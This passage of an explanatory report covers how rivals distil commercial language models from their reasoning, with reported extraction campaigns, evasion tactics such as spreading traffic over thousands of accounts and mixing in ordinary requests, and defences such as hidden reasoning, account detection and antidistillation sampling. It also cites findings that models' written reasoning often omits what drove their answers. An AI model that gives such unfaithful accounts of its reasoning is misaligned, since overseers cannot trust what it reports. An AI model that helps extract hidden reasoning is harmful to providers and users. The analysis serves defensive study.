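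A less precise explanation does not necessarily reduce trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly increased how often people relied on the AI. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. A lender could give ranges instead of adding noise, and an accurate range would not mislead an honest applicant. But ranges do not provide differential privacy, and an attacker may still learn from their ends where the decision boundary is.

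None of these three studies tested noise that a system adds as a defense. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that the distance from an input to its counterfactual stayed about the same under private training, but they did not test the counterfactuals with users. They say user studies are still needed to find out whether private explanations help people make decisions.

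## Hidden reasoning in commercial language models

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A user who asks a maths question can then see how the model set up the problem, tried a method, found a mistake and started again. This reasoning serves as an explanation of the answer and also helps a user who wants to copy the model.

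The usual way to copy a language model is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to produce the same text as a stronger one, the teacher. The student has very little to imitate if the teacher returns only an answer, such as "x = 3", but when the teacher also returns the reasoning, the student gets an example of what to write at every step. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who distil a company's model without its permission.

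### Why unfaithful reasoning is still worth copying

A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, the reasoning would have misled readers about why the model gave its answer.

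Whether the written steps caused the teacher's answer matters much less to a rival company copying the model. The company wants a student that solves problems, so the steps are useful if writing them out helps the student do that. Even wrong reasoning can help. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 examples of long reasoning, which raised its score on a mathematics competition by 40 points to 56.7%. Training on examples that ended in wrong answers reduced accuracy by only 3.2%, while disrupting the order of the steps reduced it far more. The student seems to learn habits such as checking and backtracking more than particular facts.

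A summary of a model's reasoning contains less information useful for training another model than the full reasoning does. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which student models trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

### What the companies have reported

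OpenAI has complained of distillation by rivals since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

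Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a letter dated 10 June, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave figures for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
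|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count. Also, not every exchange corresponds to one training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

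The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, while MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

OpenAI has published less detail about scale. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in the first week of July and aimed to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators obtained the reasoning through their own interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

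### How strong the attributions are

Anthropic linked the February campaigns to companies through internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests, and *metadata*, the technical information attached to each request. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

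The evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check it without the request records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic already supported.

In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and called distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one passage in the advisory can't be right as printed. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but they came out in August and September 2025.

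Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). This supports the claim that the practice is common, though it doesn't confirm the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each company.

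The six companies in the advisory did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The ministry had responded similarly when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of that earlier statement, points out that the ministry both denied the practice and defended it as normal. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry's reply to the advisory did not address the allegations against each company.

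*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. In late November, sources told The Business Times that the crackdown and tighter chip controls together threatened Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more only if it lost all its overseas computing access, so its forecast doesn't measure the effect of the distillation crackdown.

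### Hiding the reasoning and finding the accounts

Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic has also added "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests, and investigation of coordinated campaigns.

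O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a large campaign could collect a lot of reasoning. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If 0.2% of that many attempts succeeded, the attacker would get about 6,000 pieces of reasoning a day, enough to match the 17,000 examples that Li and colleagues used in three days. The failed attempts would probably expose the attacker's accounts before then. However, OpenAI could test only the kinds of attack it knew about, so other kinds might succeed more often.

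Providers also look for suspicious accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. These checks would catch some campaigns more easily than others. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send.

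The provider has to consider accounts like these together to find them. Suppose 20 accounts share a payment method, and the provider thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a copier runs such a group. Suppose also that a copier is twice as likely as an honest user to send the queries seen from each account. One account's queries raise the probability only to 0.2%. If the accounts provide independent evidence, all 20 multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and raise the probability to 99.9%. But the evidence may not be independent. Twenty employees of one company might send similar queries because they use the same software.

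In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Some resellers mix such requests with those of unrelated customers to make the pattern harder to notice. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

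Anthropic's systems can require suspected resellers, and users who appear to be in unsupported countries, to verify their identity. Anthropic bans the accounts that fail. Identity checks are weaker against resellers who use stolen customer credentials, because the real account holder may have already passed the check.

### Reasoning that makes bad training data

A provider could instead let users see the reasoning but make it less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Their method changes those probabilities, so that the model chooses token x with a probability proportional to

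exp[ (1/τ)·log p(x) + λ·Δ(x) ]

Here p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for x, and the temperature τ controls how randomly the teacher chooses. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would become if it trained on x, and λ is the weight the provider gives to this harm.

The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it calculates Δ with a *proxy*, a small model of its own:

Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log q(x)

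θ stands for the proxy's weights, q(x) is the probability it gives to x, and ℓ is its error on tasks the provider wants to protect. Training on x moves the weights in the direction ∇log q(x). The error rises fastest in the direction ∇ℓ(θ). If the two directions are similar, Δ is positive and training on x makes the proxy worse.

Calculating Δ separately for every possible token would be too slow. Savani and colleagues instead calculate ∇ℓ once and make a slightly damaged copy of the proxy by moving its weights a small step in that direction. The tokens with the highest Δ are those whose probability rises most in the damaged copy. The provider needs only two extra calculations with a small model for each token it generates.

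Suppose the teacher is solving 3x + 6 = 15 and may begin its next step with one of three words. The table uses invented values of Δ, with τ = 1.

| Next word | Δ | Ordinary probability | With λ = 1 | With λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Subtract" | −0.5 | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| "Divide" | +0.5 | 30% | 50% | 81% |
| "Try" | 0 | 20% | 20% | 12% |

Dividing by 3 also leads to the right answer, so the user loses nothing in this case. But with a high enough λ, the teacher would start to output words to which it assigns low probability, and some of them would lead to a wrong answer.

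Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, with a student from a different model family than the proxy. They compared it with ordinary sampling at temperatures that made the teacher equally accurate, and found that students learned much less from the altered reasoning. But increasing λ lowers the teacher's accuracy as well as the student's, so a provider whose customers pay for correct answers may not be willing to increase it much.

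The experiments used small models, and real copiers process what they collect. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Chinese companies evaluate the quality of the responses they receive, partly to detect countermeasures. Zhipu cleaned and standardised the reasoning it took from Claude before training on it. Paraphrasing altered reasoning might remove much of the harm, since the method depends on the exact choice of tokens. Li and colleagues give another reason for caution: they found that student models can learn well from flawed reasoning as long as its structure is sound.

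The security agencies advise American companies to alter their responses subtly only when they suspect distillation. This leaves most users' answers unchanged, but honest users who are wrongly suspected get worse answers without knowing it. If 1% of accounts belonged to copiers, and a detector flagged 90% of those and 1% of honest accounts, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

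### What honest users lose

A user who sees only an answer and a summary has fewer ways to find a mistake, because the summary may leave out the step where the model misread a number or assumed something the user knows to be false. This matters more when the model works as an *agent*, carrying out a long task by running programs and changing files. O'Shei argues that users pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. He accepts that written reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it often gives the first sign of trouble.

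In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that AI systems that reason in human language offer a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, and that developers should take care not to lose it. They mainly worry that future training methods could make reasoning unreadable or misleading. A company that hides readable reasoning from its customers can still monitor it, but customers and outside researchers then have to trust the company to look for problems and report them.

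The findings of Chen and colleagues weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Reasoning that omits a hint 75% of the time can still reveal misbehavior, even though it can't rule it out. An honest customer needs the reasoning for one task, often only when something looks wrong, while a copier needs it for thousands. A provider could therefore offer full reasoning to verified customers in limited amounts, although stolen accounts and resellers would weaken that limit.

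The copying itself can also harm honest users. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Xiaomi sent Claude saved conversations between its customers and its own models. The forwarded material included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords.

### When one user has thousands of accounts

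In the signalling game of Kumari and colleagues, the system faces one user, and blocking that user ends the game. In reality, when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. This greatly reduces the value of blocking. In the game, the system gains an extra k − r_e per unit of EX for as long as the attacker stays blocked. If the attacker returns after a time T, blocking breaks even only when EX reaches

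c_d(r − μ) / [(k − r_e)(1 − e^(−(r − μ)T))]

With the values used earlier, the break-even point is 0.20 if the attacker never returns, 0.36 if they return after ten units of time, and 2.6 if they return after one. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together instead of banning them one at a time, which in the game is an attempt to increase T.

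The game also gives each user a separate level of trust and a separate EX. A copier with 5,000 accounts can keep each one below the blocking threshold and combine what it learns from them. The system would need to estimate trust for groups of accounts and add up the value of everything each group has received. It can't do this reliably without knowing which accounts belong together, and the copier has an incentive to hide that.

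Distinguishing honest users from malicious ones is also little help in these cases. Moonshot forwarded requests that honest customers had written for their own purposes, so even a perfect test of the writer's intentions would have found nothing wrong. SenseTime bought conversations that had already taken place, so blocking every account it controlled would not have stopped it from getting them.
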